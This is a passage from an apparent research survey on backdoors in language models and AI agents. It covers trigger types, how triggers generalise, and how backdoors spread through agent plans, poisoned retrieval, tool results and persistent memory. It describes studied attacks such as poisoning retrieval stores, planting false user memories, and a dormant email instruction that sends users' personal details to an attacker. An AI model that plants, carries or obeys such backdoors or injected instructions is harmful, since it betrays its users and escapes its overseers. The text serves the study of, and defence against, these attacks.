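| Fixed string or patch | Three Latin words switch the answer to French | High if it arrives intact, but rewording or cropping can destroy it | Enormous number of possible strings or patches |
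| Style or syntax | A very formal request gets a rhyming answer | Survives a change of words, but the model must judge a matter of degree | No fixed string to find, so testers must vary how they write |
| Combination of topics | A request about both chess and gardening gets a joke at the end | Fails if either topic is missing | Topics may look normal one at a time |
| Date or deployment sign | The assistant adds a new year greeting on 1 January | Needs no message from the attacker, but works only if the system supplies the sign | Often few values to try, if testers think of varying them |
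| Several turns | A chatbot answers in verse after the user mentions tea and, later, rain | Needs the whole sequence within the model's context | Tests with single messages cannot reveal it |

*Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls inserted characters and sentences explicit triggers, and styles and sentence structures implicit ones. An explicit trigger is easy to test once found, but finding it by trying every possible string is impractical. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{15}$ possible three-token strings, and checking 1,000 a second would take about 32,000 years.

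A fixed trigger string can fail to activate a backdoor if it is in the wrong part of the prompt. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted three kinds of backdoor in two 7-billion-parameter chat models and put the trigger at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests. They conclude that position hardly matters, but this holds for only some of their backdoors. One on Llama 2 succeeded in 66% of cases with the trigger at the start and only 18% with it at the end.

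A defender may not recognise a clue to an implicit trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses a backdoor whose trigger is a question about Harry Potter in an obsessive tone. One existing scanner relies on backdoored models repeating their triggers when they generate text freely. Only one of 512 such texts was related to the backdoor. It was a question about a Harry Potter title in a normal tone, so it would not have activated the backdoor.

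Requiring several conditions at once makes chance activation much rarer, as *Lethe* (2025) notes. If two topics each occur independently in 1% of requests, both occur in 0.01%. The trigger also becomes less reliable for the attacker. If each part reaches the model 90% of the time, both parts do only 81% of the time. A defender with 1,000 candidate topics would have 499,500 pairs to check.

A trigger can be a sign of deployment in the text that the harness supplies. The agents in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) respond to the user's city, a range of network addresses, or the language or formality of the request. A tester who always works from the same office with the same settings would never try most of these. Triggers spread over several turns are even harder to test because they depend on the earlier conversation. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) treats triggers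 that build up gradually as a separate line of research from single explicit triggers.

### Whether only the original trigger works

Inputs other than the planted trigger can often activate a backdoor. Kulumba and colleagues tested the trigger's three Latin words in every order. The original order succeeded in 98.9% of cases, four of the other five in at least 96%, and the complete reversal in 69.8%. When they shuffled the nine tokens that make up the words, the model favoured French on only 12% of prompts. They attribute this difference to the model first assembling each word, which requires the right order of tokens, and then adding the words together, which mostly does not depend on order.

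Li and colleagues made ten variants of each trigger by splitting it into pieces, and these also led the models to answer harmful requests. The variants all resemble the planted trigger, so they are the kind of input near-trigger accuracy is meant to catch.

Abad and colleagues looked for triggers that do not resemble the original. They planted four kinds of backdoor in two image networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, on three standard datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet), at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%. For each test image, they then searched for small pixel changes that raised the probability of the target class and moved the features in the backdoor's direction $d$. No colour value could change by more than about an eighth of its range. At the 10% poisoning rate, these alternative triggers succeeded in 63% to 100% of cases.

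They also worked after two published repair methods, BAN and NAD, had almost eliminated the response to the original trigger. The figures below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

| Planted trigger | Original, after BAN | Alternative, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Alternative, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Slight warping of the image | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
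| Faint second image | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs remove the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. Their results are also consistent with a simpler explanation. The search tailors the changes to each image, so it may be finding adversarial examples, which fool clean networks too. The team reports no equivalent search on a clean network. On ResNet-18, an ordinary adversarial attack, which ignores the backdoor's direction, did at least as well in all 12 combinations of dataset and planted trigger with the same limit on pixel changes. The team responds that their search moves the features further along $d$. But moving the features along $d$ raises the target class's score, so any successful attack on that class would probably move them somewhat in this direction.

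Networks without a backdoor can also respond to crafted inputs in elaborate ways. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, found image changes that made a filter for explicit pictures classify demographic groups, without changing its training or weights. They call this a backdoor attack, but it is closer to an adversarial example because nobody had planted the behaviour.

*Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a backdoor can generalise, because its triggers are not tailored to single images. The attacker poisons the training data with one trigger and later uses a family of others that never appeared in training. The attacker designs all of them on a separate model and dataset, without access to the victim's network. The researchers tested 75 combinations of five image datasets, five architectures and poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1% and 5%.

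At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the unseen triggers succeeded in at least 90% of cases in every combination. At 1%, they succeeded in 92.9% to 99.9% of cases. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by up to 5.3 percentage points across all the experiments. An owner with a clean network for comparison might notice this drop.

A further test on CIFAR-10 shows that the backdoor generalises to a region of similar features, but not to every disturbance of the image. The planted trigger succeeded in 99.5% of cases and the designed family in 97.1%. Random variations within the same limited set of patterns succeeded in 75.0%, and in 93.5% when the team kept only those with internal features close to the planted trigger's. Patterns from outside the set succeeded in 10.1%, which is chance level.

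Feng and colleagues chose the planted trigger to make this region easy to reach. The success rates of most of the older attacks they tested fell further when the trigger changed, so an ordinary backdoor probably generalises less. Both studies cover only image classifiers. For language models, the evidence is limited to reordered words and fragments of the original trigger.

These results still matter for defences that reconstruct one trigger and train the model to ignore it. An attack success rate near chance shows that the repair worked for that trigger, but the defender needs to test new ones before concluding that the backdoor is gone. Abad and colleagues also point out that detecting a backdoor does not require the exact trigger, since any input that reaches the same region is enough. However, the defender then needs a way to rule out adversarial examples.

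Other defences target the mechanism inside the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to remove an unknown backdoor through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Li and colleagues remove the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, about 0.1% of the total. In six open language models, this cut attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and kept about 97% of general performance. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, methods that reshaped internal features suppressed the trigger family better than methods that cleaned the input, but often reduced clean accuracy more.

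### What reasoning changes

A system that reasons about its answer might reject an absurd one, even after the trigger has taken effect. Corallo and colleagues tested this with DeepProbLog, which combines an image network with a fixed logic program and does not reason in written steps as a language model does. In one task, the network identifies a handwritten digit and the program adds a second number that the attacker cannot alter. The team compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that learns the answer directly, testing both on four tasks with four kinds of trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%.

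Suppose the attacker wants the sum to be 13. The trigger can make the network identify every digit as 5, but the program then gives 13 only if the second number is 8, which happens about one time in ten. Corallo and colleagues call the best rate the attacker can hope for the target's reachability:

$$
R(y_t) = \max_z \Pr_c\,[K(z, c) = y_t].
$$

Here $y_t$ is the answer the attacker wants, $z$ is what the network identifies, $c$ is the second number and $K$ is the program. For multiplication, a target of 0 has 100% reachability because 0 times anything is 0, while a target of 13 has 0% because no two digits multiply to 13.

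The other two tasks were to identify a garment that must go with a given second item and to choose driving actions from a picture of a road. When the trigger was a small patch, the results followed reachability closely.

| Task and target | Reachability | ASR, ordinary network | ASR, with logic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 10.5% | 99.9% | 10.1% |
| Multiplication, 0 | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
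| Multiplication, 13 | 0% | 59.9% | 0% |
| Clothing, T-shirt | 60.5% | 99.4% | 58.8% |
| Driving, go forward | 100% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Driving, go forward and stop | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |

The program blocks only impossible answers. It does not protect a car that receives the order "go forward" at the wrong moment, because going forward is an allowed action.

The logic program also does little to stop an attacker who will accept any wrong answer. In the addition task, such an attack succeeded 92.6% of the time with the program and 98.4% without it. The backdoored network had learned to shift each digit by one, so 5 + 8 came out as 14, which is a valid sum for the wrong digit. The attack succeeded less often on multiplication (51.6% with the program, 79.8% without), though results varied widely between training runs.

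The network still learned the trigger in every case. At a poisoning rate of only 1%, triggered images formed a separate cluster in its internal features, even for targets that the program blocked. If an engineer later loosened the rules, the backdoor could start to work.

A language model's written reasoning is no such fixed barrier, because the same parameters that hold the backdoor also produce the reasoning. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* describes an earlier method, BadChain, in which the trigger causes a malicious reasoning step that changes the final answer. Reasoning did not protect the models in *Sleeper Agents* either.

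### Deliberate and accidental activation

Activation is deliberate when someone who knows the trigger presents it to get the target behaviour. It is accidental when nobody intends it, either because the real trigger turns up by chance or because the model produces the target behaviour on an input that does not contain the trigger. Only accidental activation without the trigger counts towards the false triggering rate.

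Chance appearances of the trigger and false triggering can activate a backdoor at very different rates. Suppose an assistant answers 10 million requests a day, its trigger phrase appears by chance in one request in 100 million, and the attack success rate is 90%. Chance appearances would then activate the backdoor about once every 11 days, while a false triggering rate of only 0.01% would add about 1,000 activations a day. A test of 100 ordinary requests would almost certainly miss both kinds of activation, but users might report the more frequent false ones.

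The measured rate of false activations also depends on the test data. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors that make speech models replace the transcript with a fixed phrase when one particular person speaks. In Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, the backdoor activated on 3.8% of clips in a test with other speakers. On a different collection of ordinary speech, the average was 26%, with large differences between training runs.

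The attacker needs some recordings of the victim to plant the backdoor in these models. Afterwards, the victim activates it by talking, so nobody has to send a trigger. With two minutes of real recordings of the actor Judi Dench and 18 minutes of cloned speech, the attack succeeded on 90.2% of new clips with the transcription model Whisper-medium and 97.0% with another, Parakeet. The false positive rates for other speakers were 1.7% and 0%, respectively. The backdoored Whisper made about twice as many word errors as before on one standard test, which could alert its owner.

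The attacker intends this activation, but the victim is unaware of it. A date trigger works the same way and needs no one to supply it. A third party can also supply the trigger, such as a colleague who pastes in a document containing the phrase, or a stranger who has discovered the trigger and uses it for a different purpose. By then, the attacker who planted the backdoor may have lost all access to the system. The person logged as supplying the trigger is therefore not necessarily the one who planted the backdoor, and blocking the attacker's account does not stop others from activating it.

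## How a backdoor spreads through an agent's plans, retrieval and tool calls

A backdoor triggered in a simple chatbot usually produces one bad answer. An agent, however, reads its own earlier work before each new step, so one bad step can affect everything it does later in the task. An attacker may therefore need to corrupt only one plan, retrieved document or tool result.

### How one step feeds the next

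Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BackdoorAgent*, divide each step of an agent's loop into three parts. The model writes a plan $p_t$, such as "look up the opening hours". The harness retrieves content $m_t$ from a store of documents or past experiences, and a tool returns a result $o_t$. The harness then adds all three to the context $x_t$, which here means everything the model can read at step $t$:

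$$
x_{t+1} = x_t \cup \{p_t, m_t, o_t\}.
$$

Here, $\cup$ means that the new context contains the old one plus the three additions. The plan depends on the context, the retrieval can depend on the plan, and the tool call can depend on both. Content that enters through any of the three can therefore affect all three at the next step.

As a harmless example, suppose someone has planted a rule in an office's picnic guide to order only lemonade for Tuesday picnics. The trigger is a Tuesday date, and the target behaviour is ordering only lemonade. A user asks an agent to organise a picnic for six people next Tuesday.

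| Step | Plan | Retrieved content | Tool result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Read the picnic guide and check the weather | The guide, including the planted rule | Tuesday will be dry |
| 1 | Find lemonade for six people | Last year's quantities: two bottles each | The shop has 12 bottles |
| 2 | Order 12 bottles of lemonade | The shop's delivery hours | Order confirmed |

At step 0, the rule is only a sentence in a document. At step 1 it shapes the agent's plan, and at step 2 it leads to a real order. Deleting the guide from the context after step 1 would not prevent the order, because the context already contains a plan to buy lemonade. Someone who checked only the last step would see a normal picnic order.

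The formula is simplified in that nothing ever leaves the context. Many harnesses shorten or summarise a long context, which could remove the planted rule but keep the plan that came from it.

The document in this example contains the rule itself, whereas a weight backdoor stores the rule in the model's parameters, so a document or tool result only has to contain the trigger. In *Watch Out for Your Agents!*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) trained a shopping agent to respond when products from a particular brand appeared in its search results. With 50 poisoned samples, the attack success rate (ASR) was 78%, lower than when the trigger was in the user's request. The team tested only requests for which a normal search would return that brand. If only a quarter of real searches returned it, the overall rate would be about 20%.

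A trigger in a tool result also has no effect if the agent never calls the tool. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured this with prompt injections instead of backdoor triggers. In 20 office tasks, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini followed the injected instruction in 60% of cases when it was in the first tool's result, 20% when it was in the second's and 10% when it was in the third's.

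The rate dropped mainly because the agent often finished before it reached the later tools. When it did reach the instruction, it obeyed in 12 of 18 runs at the first tool, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. These numbers are too small to show whether the agent also became more resistant as the task went on. Claude Haiku never obeyed the instruction, partly because it called fewer tools.

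### Poisoned retrieval

Agents often look things up in a large store of text, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A retriever converts the query and every stored text into lists of numbers and returns the texts whose numbers are most similar to the query's. An attacker who can add texts to the store, for instance by editing a public wiki that feeds it, can plant a backdoor without training or altering the model.

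Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, identify two conditions for such an attack. The retriever must return the poisoned text (the retrieval condition), and the text must then lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). If $R$ is the event that the retriever returns the poisoned text and $A$ is the target behaviour, then

$$
P(A) = P(R)\,P(A \mid R) + P(\text{not } R)\,P(A \mid \text{not } R).
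$$

The last term is small when the model would almost never produce the target behaviour by itself. If the retriever returns the poisoned text 80% of the time and the text triggers the target behaviour in 60% of those cases, the attack succeeds about 48% of the time.

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions from each of three datasets and a wrong answer to each question. They added five poisoned texts per question to stores of 2.7 million to 8.8 million clean texts. A model that searched once and then answered gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions from the three datasets. The attack depended on the poisoned texts both being retrieved and leading the model to that answer. When the added texts only repeated the question, the retriever returned them but the model gave the attacker's answer in 2% to 6% of cases.

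The attack was weaker against an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates falling to 72%, 58% and 52%. The team does not explain the drop, but an agent writes its own search queries, which may not match the poisoned texts. Each extra search can also bring in clean texts that contradict the poisoned ones. The wording of the queries probably does not explain the whole drop, because success fell by only 6 to 12 percentage points when the team had another model rephrase the questions in the single-search test.

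This attack targets particular questions rather than using a trigger that can be added to any request. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a version with such a trigger. When a request contains a certain phrase, the retriever returns poisoned records of past tasks, and the agent imitates them. Without the phrase, the retriever normally returns clean records. The team added between 2 and 20 poisoned records to stores of 700 to 23,000, using agents for driving, question answering and healthcare records. Accuracy without the trigger fell by less than one percentage point on average.

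The team measured each part of the attack separately. In 81.2% of triggered cases, every record the retriever returned was poisoned. When that happened, the agent chose the target action 59.4% of the time. The final harmful effect, such as a collision in the driving task, occurred in 62.6% of all triggered cases. The abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80%, but that matches the retrieval figure, not the rate of final harmful effects.

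Multiplying the first two figures gives only 48%, so the final effect must sometimes have occurred without full retrieval or without the target action. With one model, the healthcare agent chose the target action in 7.7% of the cases where retrieval succeeded, but the final effect occurred in 68.9% of cases. That agent completed only about a third of its tasks correctly without an attack, so some of these effects may have been ordinary failures.

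### How the BackdoorAgent tests worked

Earlier studies used different agents and assumptions, so their results are hard to compare. Feng and colleagues built a common test framework that replaces one component of an agent with an attacked version, leaves the others unchanged and logs every step. They released a first version in January 2026 and published an expanded one in the Findings of ACL 2026.

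The attack was tested on four kinds of agent. It was meant to make a question-answering agent give wrong answers, a coding agent do something destructive such as delete a database, a web agent buy the wrong item, and a driving agent do something unsafe such as stop suddenly.

The team grouped seven attacks from earlier work by the channel through which they enter. The memory channel covers any store the agent retrieves from, whether or not the agent wrote the contents. The table gives each attack's average ASR over the coding, question-answering and driving tasks. Feng and colleagues classify an attack as "black-box" if the attacker cannot see inside the system and "white-box" if the attacker can.

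| Channel | Attack | Attacker's access | GPT models | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | BadChain | Black-box | 43.6% | 10.4% |
| Planning | BadAgent | White-box | Not tested | Not tested |
| Memory | PoisonedRAG | White-box | 81.4% | 61.7% |
| Memory | TrojanRAG | White-box | 74.1% | 51.4% |
| Memory | AgentPoison | White-box | 78.4% | 51.3% |
| Tools | AdvAgent | Black-box | 87.7% | 23.3% |
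| Tools | DemonAgent | White-box | 32.9% | 22.8% |

The GPT models are GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, and the Claude model is Sonnet 4.5. The team also averaged the results by channel for five model families. For the main memory results, the team assumed that a fifth of the store was poisoned, and it repeated the tests at other shares for four of the families.

| Model family | Planning | Tools | Memory, 10% poisoned | Memory, 20% poisoned | Memory, 50% poisoned |
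|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 43.58% | 60.28% | 53.06% | 77.97% | 97.72% |
| Claude | 10.43% | 23.07% | – | 54.82% | – |
| Gemini | 39.49% | 48.98% | 50.39% | 75.39% | 97.00% |
| Qwen | 35.41% | 54.45% | 33.25% | 55.45% | 86.75% |
| DeepSeek | 27.84% | 42.20% | 21.84% | 38.91% | 70.83% |

Using a newer, stronger model did not make the agent much safer. GPT-5.2, which the team tested later and left out of these averages, gave similar results of about 36% for planning, 58% for tools and 71% for memory.

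### What the averages hide

Feng and colleagues conclude that memory is the most vulnerable channel in nearly all model families, but this result depends on how much of the memory store the attacker controls. When the attacker poisons a tenth of the store instead of a fifth, memory attacks outperform tool attacks only on Gemini, by less than two points, and become the weakest of the three attack types on Qwen and DeepSeek. Zou and colleagues poisoned a far smaller share, adding only a handful of texts to millions, although those texts targeted particular questions.

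The averages also combine attacks that need very different levels of access. AdvAgent, which places malicious content in the web pages an agent reads, needs no access to the system's internals and was the most successful attack on the GPT models. The tools average is much lower, at 60.28%, because it includes DemonAgent, which needs more access and succeeded far less often. For a company worried about hostile web pages, AdvAgent's 87.7% is more relevant than the average.

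Comparisons between model families have a similar problem. The planning figures for GPT and Claude come from BadChain alone, while those for Qwen and DeepSeek also include BadAgent, which did poorly on open models. On BadChain alone, DeepSeek and GPT are almost equal, at about 42% and 44%, but including BadAgent lowers DeepSeek's figure to 27.84%, making it appear much more resistant than GPT, at 43.58%.

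The web results, which the averages omit, are even more uneven. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in at most 9% of web tasks. On Gemini 3 Flash, five of the six attacks succeeded in at least 87%. On Claude, BadChain succeeded in 97% of web tasks, though it had succeeded in only 1% of coding tasks, and no other attack succeeded in any web task. Including the web task would raise Claude's planning average from 10% to 32%.

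The results show that corrupting a single component can be enough to control an agent, since at least one attack succeeded more than half the time on every model tested on coding, question answering and driving. They don't establish which channel is generally the weakest, so an organisation would have to test the channels an attacker could reach in its own agent.

### Attack success and persistence

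In the abstract, Feng and colleagues present the three GPT averages (43.58% for planning, 77.97% for memory and 60.28% for tools) as rates of "trigger persistence", but the paper's table lists the same numbers as average attack success rates. An attack success rate doesn't measure how long the trigger kept its influence, because an agent that misbehaved at once and one that misbehaved ten steps later would count equally.

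Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, define persistence in a way that does measure this. They consider a malicious tool whose description tells the agent to use it whenever a certain trigger appears. The attack is $\epsilon$-persistent if, in every round where the trigger is present, the agent chooses that tool with a probability of at least $\epsilon$:

$$
\text{trigger present in round } t \;\Rightarrow\; P(\text{agent chooses the malicious tool in round } t) \ge \epsilon.
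$$

An attack that works 90% of the time in round 2 but only 5% in round 20 is at most 0.05-persistent.

The team tested a simple version of the attack in a 20-round task. The trigger appeared once per run, in a round from the 2nd to the 20th, and the team ran each position 20 times. A model with 7 billion parameters ignored the malicious tool from the start. A related model with 72 billion parameters sometimes chose it in early rounds, but its attack success rate soon fell almost to zero. With so few runs, a result of zero at any position is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%.

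The tool's description was in the context throughout, but content can remain there and stop affecting what the agent does, so the update rule alone doesn't determine whether an attack persists. Feng and colleagues argue that memory attacks last because the harness keeps re-adding the poisoned content. This is plausible, but their figures can't confirm it because they don't report success for each round.

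### Why the agent can still finish its task

An agent can achieve the attacker's goal and complete the user's task in the same run. Feng and colleagues judge the coding agent's work by unit tests, which check whether the finished program produces the right outputs. A program can pass them even if the agent deleted a database while writing it. In the coding task, AgentPoison succeeded against Claude in 86.52% of triggered runs, and Claude completed the user's task in 85.40% of those same runs. Claude's accuracy without an attack was 75.80%.

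The two outcomes must have coincided in many runs. If both rates come from the same runs, the share in which both happened is at least

$$
\text{ASR} + \text{accuracy} - 100\% = 86.52\% + 85.40\% - 100\% \approx 72\%.
$$

An owner who tracked only completed tasks would have thought the agent was working well.

The same calculation reveals a problem with the question-answering results. With GPT-5-mini, PoisonedRAG had an ASR of 93.48%, and the agent's accuracy in the same runs was 57.38%. At least half of the runs must have counted as both successful attacks and correct answers, even though the stated goal of the attack was to produce wrong answers. The team probably counted something else as success, such as the attacker's content appearing somewhere in the agent's work. These success rates do not show how often a user would have received a wrong answer.

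The attacks also sometimes reduced accuracy. GPT-5-mini's question-answering accuracy fell from 77.64% without an attack to between 45% and 59% under attack. Kimi K2's fell from 71.25% to 56.39% under AgentPoison, according to the paper's table. The paper's text reports an increase instead, but it uses the figure for a different attack. An attack can therefore go unnoticed when the task's test doesn't measure the harm it causes, but a drop in accuracy may reveal it when the test does.

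### When errors compound

An early error can grow over a run or fade away. Let $e_t$ be the size of the error at step $t$, and suppose each step multiplies it by a constant $k$:

$$
e_{t+1} = k\,e_t.
$$

If $k$ is 1.2, the error is about six times as large after ten steps. If the agent partly corrects itself at each step, so that $k$ is 0.8, about a tenth of the error remains after ten steps.

In driving, an error has many chances to grow because each action changes the situation the agent faces next. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with its heading off by one degree drifts about 35 centimetres sideways every second. After five seconds it is 1.7 metres off course and may be in another lane, where the next decision is harder. In question answering, a wrong document mainly affects one answer, and a later search may contradict the document.

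Feng and colleagues observed this effect. On five open models, BadChain succeeded in 92% to 98% of driving tasks but only 12% to 22% of question-answering and coding tasks. DemonAgent showed a similar pattern on the ten models in the main tests. Its attack success rate in driving was at least 50% on nine of them, and it never exceeded 27% in the other two tasks.

However, BadChain was no more successful in driving than in coding on the two GPT models. With GPT-5-mini, for example, it succeeded in 44% of driving tasks and 51% of coding tasks. The target behaviours also differ in difficulty. A sudden stop takes one wrong decision, while deleting a database takes a working command and the permission to run it. A high ASR in driving could therefore be due to an easy target rather than compounding. A better test would measure how much runs with the trigger differ from runs without it after each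 step. The framework logs the data for this, but the team does not report such a comparison.

Ordinary errors are more direct evidence that mistakes accumulate. If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the chance of a faultless run of $t$ steps is $p^t$. At 99% per step, this is about 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that real models can do worse than this, because their accuracy per step falls as a task goes on.

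In one experiment, models kept a running total of numbers from a list. When researchers put wrong totals into a model's earlier answers, the model made more mistakes later, even though it had everything it needed for each new step. Making models larger did not fix this. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided the problem, so a backdoor's first bad step may degrade the rest of the run less in such models. The experiment tested only how models respond to errors in their own earlier arithmetic, so these models could still follow a false document.

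In real tasks, the error is often in something the agent produced and then relies on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that reuse an early mistake, such as a wrong table or a faulty diagnosis, as if it were correct. Their later work can then be internally consistent but wrong. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake that may remain text in a conversation can become a deleted file when the agent has access to live software.

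Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a Claude model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. None of these runs involved a backdoor. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it does not measure how often agents notice an early error and recover.

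Wang and colleagues also asked whether returning the agent to its state just before the error would have fixed the run. It would have in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. Rewinding an agent with a backdoor would often fail too, because the rule would still be in its parameters or in the store it retrieves from.

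## How a backdoor persists in memory across sessions

An agent usually starts each session with a fresh context, so a plan or search result from an earlier task no longer affects what it does. But anything saved to persistent memory, such as notes on the user's preferences, carries over.

A backdoor can use this memory in two ways. In a memory backdoor, the model is clean, but an attacker has planted a dormant instruction or a false fact in its memory. In a stateful weight backdoor, the model's parameters hold the hidden rule, and the memory only records how far the attack has progressed.

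### Writing a rule now and retrieving it later

Matsuoka describes a memory backdoor in two steps. An input $s$, such as a web page, causes the agent to write a rule $r$ to memory. A later input $t$ causes it to retrieve the rule and act on it. In slightly simplified notation,

$$
m_1 = \text{Write}(m_0, r \mid s), \qquad a = \pi(x, t, \text{Retrieve}(m_1, t)).
$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the memory before and after the write, $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $x$ is the rest of the current input, and $a$ is the resulting action.

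For example, a recipe page might lead an assistant to save a note that the user wants every dinner plan to end with rhubarb pie. Three weeks later, the user asks for a dinner plan, the harness retrieves the note, and the assistant adds the pie. The request for a dinner plan is the trigger, although it doesn't mention pie and the user has never seen the rule. Someone would have to check both sessions to see the whole attack.

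The rule also has to survive in storage between these two inputs. Memory systems shorten, merge and delete entries, which can destroy a planted rule or make it stronger. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao et al., 2026) notes that when a system condenses a poisoned entry into a general lesson, the lesson may gain retrieval priority and seem more authoritative. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) gives the example of a document with payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. If the stored note leaves out the date, the agent may still follow the instructions in July.

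An attack therefore needs four separate events: writing, storage, retrieval and activation. Chen and colleagues measured how often attacks got through each one in 310 test cases. They ran every case on 24 combinations of two agent harnesses, four memory systems and three models.

| Event | Share of all cases |
|---|---|
| The memory system accepts a write | 91.1% |
| The malicious content is in memory afterwards | 84.2% |
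| The agent retrieves it in a later task | 76.1% |
| The agent lets it shape its decisions | 53.7% |
| The harmful effect occurs | 50.3% |

The largest drop comes after retrieval, when about three in ten of the remaining attacks fail because the agent does not act on what it retrieved. The earlier steps stop few attacks, but every test began with the attacker's content already in front of the agent, and the team designed each later task to give the agent a natural reason to look that content up. An attacker outside the laboratory would have to bring about both conditions.

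### False memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied documents that make an assistant store a false fact about its user. For example, a marketing page might make the assistant record that the user prefers a certain brand of drink. The attacker controls only the document and cannot see the memory or take part in later conversations.

The team tested six models on 700 pairs, each made up of a document and a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says, and in the other 200, what an agent does with its tools. They then tested retrieval and use separately, in new sessions without the document. Half of the later requests were on a topic related to the false memory, and half were not.

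The table shows the results for memories meant to change an agent's actions. In these tests, each model wrote its own memories with a tool, a separate program chose which to retrieve, and the later requests were on related topics.

| Model | Memory written | Memory retrieved | Retrieved memory acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
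| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's introduction calls the 60% to 89% range a retrieval rate, but it is the share of retrieved memories that the agents acted on.

Claude rarely wrote the false memory, but when the memory was already present, Claude acted on it in 60% of cases. A model that resists writing a false memory can therefore still act on one written by something else, such as an earlier model in the same product.

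The topic of the later request works as the trigger. For unrelated requests, the retrieval program selected the false memory only 13% to 18% of the time, and agents that had the memory acted on it 6% to 17% of the time. The pattern was even stronger for memories meant to change conversation.

For related requests, the whole chain succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases, depending on the model. Multiplying the three rates for GPT-5.4 gives

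$$
0.970 \times 0.98 \times 0.83 \approx 79\%,
$$

which is higher than the best measured result. The steps are therefore not independent. One possible reason is that the memories that are easiest to plant are not the ones that agents follow most readily.

The design of the memory system matters too. When a separate program decided what to save, the writing rate for GPT-5.5 fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. The wording of the attack also made a large difference. The team used an automated search to find wording that worked across many documents. An older attack, tested for comparison, succeeded in only 2.5% of cases on GPT-5.5.

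The team also tried some of the attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. The false memory got through in 24 of 25 cases each on ChatGPT and Claude, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi. These attacks had already worked in the main experiment, so the results show that real products are vulnerable, but not how often a new attack would succeed.

### An email that waits for a sensitive topic

A planted memory can also contain an instruction. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner et al., 2026) tests a simulated email assistant that reads one malicious message and saves an instruction from it. The instruction stays dormant until the user discusses money, health, law, tax or identity documents, and is then meant to make the assistant send the user's message to the attacker.

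The team compared four kinds of memory. After the malicious email, the assistant went through 100 harmless sessions before the user raised a sensitive topic. An attack counted as successful only if all the personal details in the user's message reached the attacker.

| Memory | What the model reads in a new session | ASR, Gemini 3.1 Pro | ASR, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | Every note the agent has saved | 85% | 15% |
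| Mem0 | The ten most relevant facts that a second model has extracted | 80% | 85% |
| Retrieval (RAG) | The eight most relevant pieces of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Full history | As much past conversation as fits | 100% | 60% |
| No memory | Nothing from earlier sessions | 5% | 0% |

These figures cover the whole chain, so they do not show whether a failed attack broke down at writing, retrieval or activation. The success rate on Gemini did not decline steadily as the number of harmless sessions rose from 0 to 100, but it depended heavily on their order. When the team shuffled the sessions 20 times for the full-history memory, the success rate was 100% for 14 orders and much lower for the other six. Small differences between the memory types therefore mean little.

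The tests also assume a strong attacker who knows the assistant's instructions and memory design and can refine the email against a copy of the system. When the team reused the emails designed for GPT-5-mini on the larger GPT-5, the ASR was 70% with retrieval, 35% with the full history, 5% with the explicit list and 0% with Mem0. Emails designed for GPT-5 would probably do better, but the team considered that test too expensive.

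Das and colleagues give one reason ordinary defences against prompt injection miss such attacks. Those defences treat tool results, such as the text of an email, as untrusted. But once the instruction is in memory, the harness loads it into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a session, which models learn to treat as trusted. They also cite earlier demonstrations against the deployed versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which the vendors later patched.

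### A weight backdoor that saves its progress

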